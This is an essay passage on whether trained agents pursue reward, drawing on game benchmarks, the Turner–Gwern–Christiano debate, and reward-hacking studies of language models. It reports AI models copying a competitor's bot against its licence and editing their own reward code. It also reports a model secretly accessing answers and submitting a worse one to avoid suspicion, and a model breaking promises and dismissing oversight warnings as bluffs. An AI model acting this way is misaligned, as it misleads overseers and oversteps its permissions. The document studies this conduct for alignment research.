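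The clearest evidence of missed opportunities comes from SuperTux, an open-source game much like Super Mario Bros. Fujinuma and colleagues gave eleven models a slow run of 9,498 frames from GPT-5.6 Sol's online play and asked them to improve it. The best model cut it to 8,412 frames, or by 11 per cent. When the same models were asked to start from nothing, three never reached the goal, but the other eight finished in 1,844 to 2,405 frames. The slowest of these eight runs was 3.5 times as fast as the best run that built on the slow one.

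DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced the fastest run from scratch, at 1,844 frames, so it was able to find a faster route than the one in its seeded run, which took 9,428 frames and was among the least improved. Starting from a working run seems to have kept the models making small changes near the route they already had. One bad edit can ruin such a run, so most large changes look worse at first, much as a clumsy neo-slide slows a Trackmania driver down.

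More testing may weaken this effect. When agents could test up to 200 versions in each turn, GLM 5.2 started from a human recording of the first level of Super Mario Land and came close to the world record. With the same limit in SuperTux, agents made much larger improvements to a seed, but that seed was a human run with 13 deaths, which left a lot of obvious waste to remove.

An 18,834-frame run of Super Mario Bros., published in 2003 by a player called Bisqwit, had much less waste. Starting from that run, GPT-5.6 Sol produced a version three frames (a twentieth of a second) faster after 200 turns. This was not a new record, because human players had beaten Bisqwit's run long before. In a separate test, an agent combined two other near-optimal runs and saved 26 frames over the better one.

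The benchmark did not include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable, so its results do not show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do. Results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that at least one of them explores much better than the models the benchmark tested.

### How much is recall?

Speedrunners have documented Mario and Pokémon in great detail, and a model that repeats a trick from a wiki has not discovered it. To test whether agents rely on such knowledge, Fujinuma and colleagues paired Pokémon with Tuxemon, a similar open-source game that far fewer people have written about. In both tests, the agents received a seed and the same number of turns to improve it.

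| | Pokémon Blue | Tuxemon |
|---|---|---|
| Largest improvement on the seed | 24.4% (Kimi K3) | 5.9% (GLM 5.3) |
| Models that never reached the target | None | 4 of 11 |

The models also ranked differently in the two games. Kimi K3 led by a wide margin in Pokémon but made no improvement in Tuxemon, while Inkling-Small came last in Pokémon and third in Tuxemon. Fujinuma and colleagues infer that the models' training text included material about Pokémon.

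That is plausible, but the seeds were not equally good. The Pokémon seed was Opus 5's online run, which still included both blackouts, and Kimi K3's large improvement came from avoiding one of them. Avoiding a blackout takes ordinary care and no special knowledge of Pokémon. The Tuxemon seed was a scripted route, which may have had fewer mistakes to correct. A fairer comparison would use seeds that were equally far from the best possible run in each game.

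In SuperTux, by contrast, eight models found fast routes without a seed, even though the game is also much less documented than its commercial counterpart. They may have relied on general knowledge of platform games, for example that running right and jumping over gaps usually leads to the exit, rather than on memory of the level.

What a model remembers about a game can also mislead it. Fujinuma and colleagues mention that Gemini 2.5 Pro confused different versions of Pokémon and looked for tea when the game required soda. An agent with no knowledge of Pokémon would not have made that mistake, but it would also have been very unlikely to try giving a character a drink.

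### Taking a finished bot in StarCraft

In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra used other people's code to play StarCraft well without exploring the game. It did this in StarSkirmish, a contest between computer-controlled players, or bots, in the strategy game StarCraft: Brood War. Each language model has an hour to write a bot that must gather resources, build a base and fight on one of three maps, according to *直接搬用他人代码，OpenAI GPT‑6 Astra在《星际争霸》AI对战中作弊被抓包* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

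Astra's own bot lost to strong opponents, according to *GPT-6 Astra d'OpenAI, frustré de perdre à StarCraft, décide de tricher*. The model then downloaded Stardust, a leading bot that the programmer Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen developed in 2020, and entered its code in the contest. The organizer, Kai McPheeters, removed the copied code and let Astra continue. A few hours later, McPheeters reported that the repaired bot could beat top-tier opponents. Astra may have been able to build a strong bot without copying one, though it could have taken ideas from Stardust's code.

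An agent trained only by playing StarCraft could not have done this, because it can only make moves in the game. Astra could write programs and download files, and it had the background knowledge to look for a bot that someone else had made. It is unknown whether training had ever rewarded Astra for something similar. Programmers often reuse published code, so Astra may well have been applying an ordinary programming habit where it didn't belong.

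The licence on bmnielsen's *Stardust* page forbids entering a modified copy in a StarCraft AI competition without written consent. It is unclear whether Astra had read that condition, or what its instructions said about using other people's code. Headlines such as Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) give the model a motive that the known facts don't establish. Astra did not tamper with the scoring, so the copied bot still had to win its matches.

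## Whether unfound reward counts against the reward-maximizer picture

An agent that scores nothing in Montezuma's Revenge does not seem much like a reward maximizer. *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by AI alignment researcher Alex Turner, argues more generally against the expectation that very capable trained agents will want reward above everything else. The argument relies partly on the related fact that training responds only to rewards the agent has received.

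### Turner's argument

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press changes the robot's network so that the robot gets better at recognizing trash, picking it up and carrying it to the bin. Turner suggests calling the reward a "cognition-updater", because the word "reward" makes it sound like something the robot must enjoy.

Later, the robot becomes clever enough to understand what the button does, and it could press the button itself. But that would only make it press the button more, and nothing in its training so far has made it care about that. If it cares about clearing away trash, it even has a reason to leave the button alone, because a robot that kept pressing the button would stop collecting trash.

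The essay originally claimed that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. Turner corrected this in November 2022 because it isn't true of policy gradients in general. The revised version claims only that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. This is closer to the REINFORCE formula, which raises the probability of an action without necessarily strengthening the computations that produced it on that occasion.

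Convergence theorems, such as the one for Q-learning, seem to contradict Turner because they guarantee that an agent eventually learns to collect the largest return available. If a drug on the other side of the world gave an enormous reward, an agent that met the theorem's conditions would eventually travel there to take it. Turner answers that real agents don't meet those conditions. A robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so no sensible designer would make it explore that way. An agent can therefore fail to find the reward for seizing the button, just as it can fail to find the chest at the far end of the corridor.

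Another objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner points out that training selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and that goal is the only red object, training favours agents that head for red objects just as much as agents that want reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their main aim.

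Game-playing agents have made this kind of substitution. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. It did well in training because running right led to the coin.

Turner concedes that AIXI, the idealized learner, maximizes reward by construction, and that a person who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be may come to care more about reward itself. Turner also accepts that an agent that happened to press its reward button early in training would become more likely to press it again, and advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can understand what pressing it would do. The argument therefore depends in part on the agent not finding the button by chance, just as DQN's low scores depended on its not finding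 the rewards by chance.

### Agents that plan, and agents that learn to track reward

The writer Gwern objects that Turner's argument covers only a narrow class of algorithms and that many others, especially those that plan, do optimize reward. Turner has since added a note restricting the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment.

Gwern and Turner disagree about AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess by searching a tree of possible moves. A neural network estimates how good each position is, so the search doesn't have to continue to the end of the game. Gwern regards the network as a store of earlier search results. With enough further search, its errors stop affecting the choice of move, which then depends only on which moves win. Programs of this kind will give up pieces or territory when they are ahead to make the win safer, since the reward depends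 on winning and not on the margin. Turner replies that the real program relies heavily on learned estimates, so the whole system may pursue something that only correlated with winning in the past.

Both descriptions can be right, depending on how much a program searches. A chess program that could search to the end of the game would choose moves by the true result, but one that looks only a few moves ahead depends on its estimates and will repeat any systematic mistake in them.

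Gwern also argues that a policy-gradient method can itself produce an agent that tracks reward. Suppose we use REINFORCE to train a small network that receives no input on a two-armed bandit where only the left arm gives reward. The network learns to choose left. If someone then swaps the arms and stops the training, it keeps choosing left forever, even though the right arm now gives the reward.

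A network with a memory can be trained on arms that swap from time to time, with its past rewards as input. After training, it changes arms following a few losses in a row, even though its weights are fixed. Suppose the good arm gives a reward in 80 per cent of rounds and the bad arm in 20 per cent, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the arms have just swapped. Each loss multiplies the odds of a swap by four. The odds are 1:99 before the first loss, 64:99 after three and 256:99 after four, so a network that has learned to do this well will switch after about four losses.

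The network without a memory behaves like the agent in the corridor that keeps going left after the display drops to 0. The network with a memory stops when the reward stops. REINFORCE trained both, so knowing the training algorithm isn't enough to tell whether an agent responds to reward. That also depends on what the agent can observe and how much its tasks vary.

### How much does incomplete exploration matter?

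The longest dispute in the comments under *Reward is not the optimization target* concerns exploration. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects that in a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world, a policy like "select actions that I expect would lead to reward" will tend to do better than one that tries to complete the task, so training should favour it over time. He doubts that incomplete exploration would prevent this unless reward matched task completion perfectly, which he calls "an extremely strong condition".

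Suppose a grader rewards bad answers instead of good ones on 1 per cent of tasks. In 100,000 training episodes, the agent meets about 1,000 of these tasks, and some of its ordinary mistakes on them will earn reward. It keeps coming across the difference between the task and the reward without having to search for it, whereas an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge has to search for the key.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain learns, thinks incomplete exploration is very important here. He writes that for a living person, "perfect exploration entails that you try dropping an anvil on your head". In the first few episodes, completing the task and getting reward may happen together, and an agent could come to want either or both. If it comes to want to complete the task and already understands its situation well, it may avoid experiences that would change what it wants.

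Richard Ngo, also an alignment researcher, agrees and adds that the agent doesn't need to do this deliberately, since "incomplete exploration may lead to agents which learn non-reward goals before convergence". Lukas Finnveden takes a middle position. He finds Byrnes's account plausible if reward almost always matches the task and departs from it only when the agent seizes control of the reward. He finds it less plausible if there are always small differences, as when people rate an AI system's answers and the system can nearly always score slightly better by working out what they will rate highly. Byrnes replies that training doesn't always produce the policy with the higher reward, because other features of the training may favour one that earns slightly less.

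Turner gives an example in which an agent leaves reward uncollected on purpose. Training gave the agent 1 point for each raspberry, and the agent now wants raspberries. A blueberry worth 100 points lies at the end of a maze. The agent predicts that eating the blueberry would change its weights and make it chase blueberries, so it stays out of the maze.

Jacob Cannell objects that it would be strange for this agent to be able to predict how a reward would change its weights, yet not use the same ability to get more reward. He expects EfficientZero, a planning agent related to MuZero, to go for the blueberry. Turner answers that people recognized vices as traps long before they knew anything about the brain's reward circuits.

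Cannell is probably right about existing game agents, which choose actions by their predicted return and have no other preference to protect. The agent Turner describes needs a settled preference and an understanding of its own training, and no Atari agent has shown either. Nothing suggests that DQN avoided the pyramid's other 22 rooms to protect what it valued.

### What missing a reward rules out

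Unfound reward refutes the claim that trained agents are optimal in the sense of collecting the most reward the environment allows, and the scores in Pitfall alone show this. A weaker claim would be that an agent is optimal if it does as well as possible given the information it has. Rothschild's shopkeeper, who settles on the worse price, would pass that test, and so would AIXI with a bad prior. DQN would fail it because it never calculates whether to keep searching.

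*Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, hypothesizes that maximizing reward is enough to produce most of the abilities people associate with intelligence, including perception, language and social skills. This claim is easy to confuse with the reward-maximizer picture, but it is different. It concerns what a powerful learner could become in a rich environment, and it could be true even if the resulting agent never thought about reward.

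DQN learned nothing from the score in Montezuma's Revenge, but agents could learn from the same score once researchers started them near the rewards. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that a sufficiently powerful learner would have reached those rewards without help. "Powerful" then has to include the ability to find rewards as well as to learn from them. The games therefore count against the idea that reward is enough for any learning algorithm, which "Reward Is Enough" doesn't claim.

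The view that agents are reward-shaped fits the evidence well. If an agent's habits come only from rewards it has received, it should ignore a chest it has never opened and change its behavior once someone leads it there. The second prediction is more demanding, and Go-Explore and the experiments with human demonstrations largely support it. An agent's failure to find a reward is weaker support, because the view is compatible with almost any final score, including those of the agent that found the blinking glitch in Q\*bert and the agents that didn't.

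Unfound reward is very weak evidence about whether an agent is reward-seeking, since a reward-seeker also misses reward it doesn't know about. Two agents could explore in the same way, one out of habit and the other because it expects reward. Before reaching the first key, neither expects reward from the route to it. If each fails to find the key in 99 runs out of 100, a failure gives no reason to think the agent is one kind rather than the other.

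The original version of MuZero averaged 0 in both Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, even though MuZero plans for the highest predicted return. A score of zero therefore doesn't prove that an agent is not pursuing reward.

Some behaviour, such as the leftover sliding of Yosh's Trackmania agent, looks like a habit that persists after the reward for it has stopped. But an agent that chose its actions by predicted return would also keep sliding until it updated its predictions. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter needs an agent that knows about a reward, can take it, and would have to give up something else to do so.

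### Reward within reach

Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came close to this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a version of the language model Claude on a series of tasks it could game, beginning with flattery and ending with altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. Then they gave it a task in which it could edit the code that computed its own reward. Training had never rewarded such an edit, and the model made one in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials.

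Turner takes the low rate as support for his view that trained systems don't care about the reward signal itself, since the model could read the code and nearly always left it alone. But the rate is also consistent with an agent that hardly ever tried editing the code and so had no chance to learn from doing it. In that case, the edit would be like a key in a hard-exploration game that the agent never reaches because the route is too long. The edits that did occur also count somewhat against a strong version of Turner's claim, because the model had practised only milder kinds of gaming.

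Further training could show whether the edit was merely undiscovered. If a model tried it once in 10,000 episodes, a million episodes would contain about 100 rewarded edits, and the rate might then climb quickly. Such a rise would show only that the model had learned a rewarded habit, not why it made the edit.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, also at Anthropic, told a model about ways to cheat before training it on real coding tasks where those cheats worked. This resembles giving a game agent a human demonstration. Because the model already knew about the cheats, the study can't show how often a model would have discovered them unaided.

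After training rewarded the model for cheating, it also misbehaved in situations unlike those it had trained on. Højmark and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models come to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task. It could also be a habit that spread more widely than anyone intended. The wider misbehaviour decreased when the prompt presented the cheating as acceptable, for example because it helps developers find and repair weak spots.

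*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to get the same protection by changing a model's beliefs instead of its prompt. It trained Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The documents did not protect the model, which is a reason for caution about any experiment that relies on beliefs implanted this way.

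A model may also find a way to get full marks and not use it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, which gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution. It reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An observer who saw only the score might have concluded that the model had missed the reward or didn't care about it, when it had considered how someone might judge the result.

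### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI ran the most informative test so far. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's work during training.

Højmark and colleagues' definition is narrower than Turner's in that it requires the model to have some representation of the grader or the reward and to act on that representation.

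Researchers change a model's belief and see whether its behaviour follows. They train two copies of the model on invented documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks. One copy's documents say that a grader rewards a certain style of programming and that company leaders prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. None of the documents describe how an AI system behaves, so the model can't imitate an example.

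The opposing preference proved essential. In early trials without it, a model that learned one party's preference tended to attribute it to everyone else. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that European law favoured a certain style and attributed that preference to the leaders too.

If R is the share of answers that use style f, the measure is

gap = R(grader wants f, leaders want the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, leaders want f)

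A positive gap means that the model follows the grader more than the leaders. For most comparisons, the researchers convert each share R to log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), before subtracting, so that the gap doesn't shrink merely because a style was already very common or very rare.

To check the method, they trained one model to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming problems, each model most strongly preferred the party it was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers blame weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader, but the check still partly failed.

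They then tested four checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed to improve ability and included no safety training. The preference for the grader grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, on average across 14 sets of tasks. Comparisons that left out the grader, such as users against leaders, changed little, so the later model had not simply become more responsive to anything it read. The increase was clear on some tasks but weak or uncertain on others.

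Programming style is harmless, so the researchers repeated the test with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents taught the model | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leaders want honesty | 40% | 87% |
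| Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Difference in percentage points | 16 | 78 |

On the log-odds scale, the gap is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. A similar pattern appeared in a task where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a report.

The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise at about the same 87 per cent rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing the task did not make it less honest. It nearly stopped breaking the promise when it learned that the grader rewards honesty, even though the leaders supposedly wanted the task finished. A model with a fixed habit of finishing tasks no matter what would not have changed its behaviour so much.

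The same researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the model based on OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in the one based on Kimi K2.5. None of the documents mentioned editing tests, so the training had affected more than test editing.

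This is good evidence that training on reward can make a language model more sensitive to what it thinks earns reward. It is weaker evidence that the model weighs the grader's preferences against its developers' and chooses the grader's. In its written reasoning, o3 almost never mentioned what the leaders or users wanted, and it often seems to have remembered only one of the two preferences. The researchers think a model recalls best what matters to it, and their check with the trained models supports that, but forgetting a preference is different from overriding it.

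The evidence of an increase over training also comes from one run of one model. The tasks were mostly short, and training on the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. If the test found no effect in another model, that could mean either that the model was indifferent to its grader or that the documents had failed to change its beliefs.

### Hints in the prompt

An easier test is to mention the reward in the prompt. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a task where the instructions call for an even number but a hint indicates that an odd number will earn the reward. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one or the released version, which had gone through safety training. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt made clear that doing so would be misaligned.

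The late checkpoint also followed a hint that the researchers had rewritten in Brainfuck, an almost unreadable programming language, after decoding it by reasoning alone. When a prompt warned that people would review any case in which the model used the hint, it sometimes decided that the warning was a bluff. An agent with no interest in the reward would have little reason to make this effort, though a model that mistakes the hint for the real task might.

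A capable model may recognize the conflict in prompts like these as a test, which is a serious weakness. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference directly, both o3 checkpoints moved towards it, but the method did not consistently rank the late checkpoint above the early one. For the newer GPT-5.5, adding a one-line label suggesting that the task contained a subtle bug reversed the result. In two comparisons, the model favoured the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points without the label, and went against it by 9 and 5 points with it.

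Written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either, because a model can think about how it will be graded and still answer honestly. OpenAI found in March 2026 that its models reasoned more about how a task was graded or overseen as training for ability went on, including while playing games. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* re-examines the published transcripts and questions whether they support OpenAI's interpretation. It also notes that successful cheating stayed very rare over the same period of training, and that OpenAI had not called such reasoning harmful in itself.

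Evidence from inside the network is harder to dismiss. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, in which researchers found an internal representation connected with graders. When the researchers suppressed its influence, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. The representation was therefore helping to produce rewarded behaviour, regardless of what the model wrote in its reasoning.

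Even a model that clearly pursues reward might want it for its own sake, or might want to avoid changes to its weights so that it can pursue something else later. In the discussion of the odd-number task, one commenter argues that such open cheating suggests the model wants reward for its own sake, because a model with a hidden plan would behave well while people were watching. The researchers' side replies that "we can't tell what it is". The model's reasoning is so long and tangled that it supports several interpretations, and a model might reasonably expect developers to release it despite some cheating.

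Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes other motives a model might have, such as wanting training to reinforce its current behaviour or wanting developers to deploy it. In training, either could look much like wanting a high score. The essay presents some of these motives as at least as plausible as a desire for reward.

### How reward-seeking could itself go unfound

An agent can't be rewarded for thinking about reward until it does so. Reward-seeking is therefore one more kind of behaviour that training has to come across before it can strengthen it. *Physics of RL* turns this into a simple mathematical model. Let p be the probability that an agent reasons about reward in a given episode, R its average reward when it does, and L its average reward when it relies on skills specific to the task. Its expected reward is

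pR + (1 − p)L

If p is a logistic function of a single adjustable quantity z, which means that p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the slope of expected reward with respect to z is

p(1 − p)(R − L)

Suppose reasoning about reward helps a little, with R = 0.6 and L = 0.5. The slope is 0.025 when p is one half but only about 0.0001 when p is one in a thousand, so training strengthens the rare behaviour about 250 times more slowly. If p is zero, the slope is zero and the behaviour never appears, however useful it would have been. Meanwhile, the agent's ordinary skills keep improving, and once L catches up with R, reasoning about reward has no advantage.

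Training on many different tasks can favor reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards can help across tasks even when skill at one puzzle is useless in the next. In the essay's simulations, reward-seeking became dominant once there were enough different environments, and it took more environments when reward-seeking was rarer at the start. The simulations assume that reward-seeking earns reward and carries over well from task to task, so they show when it would spread under those assumptions, but not that it spreads in real training.

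Under this model, an agent that trains on one Atari game is an unfavourable case, because it has a single environment and nothing in its starting weights resembles a thought about reward. A language model trains on text about rewards, graders and AI training before its first rewarded episode, so p may be well above zero from the start.

### What Turner withdrew, and what he predicts

Turner has since given up one of his arguments for this reason. He had reasoned that wanting reward could become an agent's main goal only if it took hold early in training, when the agent wouldn't yet know what reward was. People come to value their friends and interests long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. Language models learn about reward first, so Turner now accepts that a model could have thoughts about reward at the outset and that training could strengthen them.

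He also considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. Models are trained on many stories in which clever AI systems chase reward, and they may imitate those systems. Giving a language model a chosen priority has also proved easier than he expected, and someone could choose reward as that priority.

Turner stands by his main conclusion, however, and thinks critics have confused two kinds of behaviour, both called reward hacking. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to satisfy the stated requirements, such as writing the expected test results into a program that is supposed to compute them. In reward optimization, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the function that produces it. He thinks nearly all the cheating seen so far in language models is specification gaming.

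By that standard, the Q\*bert glitch is also specification gaming, because the agent found an unintended way to score and the training setup counted the points correctly. Some cases are harder to classify. For example, a model asked to make a program run faster might alter the timer so that it always shows zero. The timer can be described as part of the reward function or as an instrument that the function reads, like a camera, but either way the person who wanted a faster program doesn't get one.

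The distinction matters more for predicting what a model will do next. A model that games tests in programming tasks may do nothing similar elsewhere, while one that pursues the reward signal itself should do so wherever it can. Højmark and colleagues' results fall between the two. Their models adjusted to whatever the grader appeared to reward, which is broader than a single trick, but they had no way to seize the signal in those experiments.

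Turner has set conditions under which he would admit that he was wrong. He predicts that nobody will publish a system with all of these features:

- It chooses more reward without completing the task over completing the task without more reward, in more than 70 per cent of clear choices and across varied tasks.
- The preference comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, with no instruction to maximize reward and no training on examples of doing so.
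- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by changing the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise 87 per cent of the time, but this doesn't meet the conditions, because breaking the promise was a way of finishing the task and the model didn't interfere with its reward.

Turner also predicts that even if someone meets the first set of conditions, they won't be able to show that reinforcement learning alone caused such a preference. Showing this would require repeating the result with a model that had never read anything about AI, removing the stereotype of the badly behaved AI system from a model and finding that the preference remained, or tracing the preference to the training process by some other convincing analysis.

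The language models in these experiments were all trained on a lot of text about AI. Atari agents aren't trained on text, but they see only the screen, which may show the score but never shows the code that turns it into reward. To give such an agent the choice Turner describes, an experimenter would have to put the reward mechanism inside the game, where the agent could find it.
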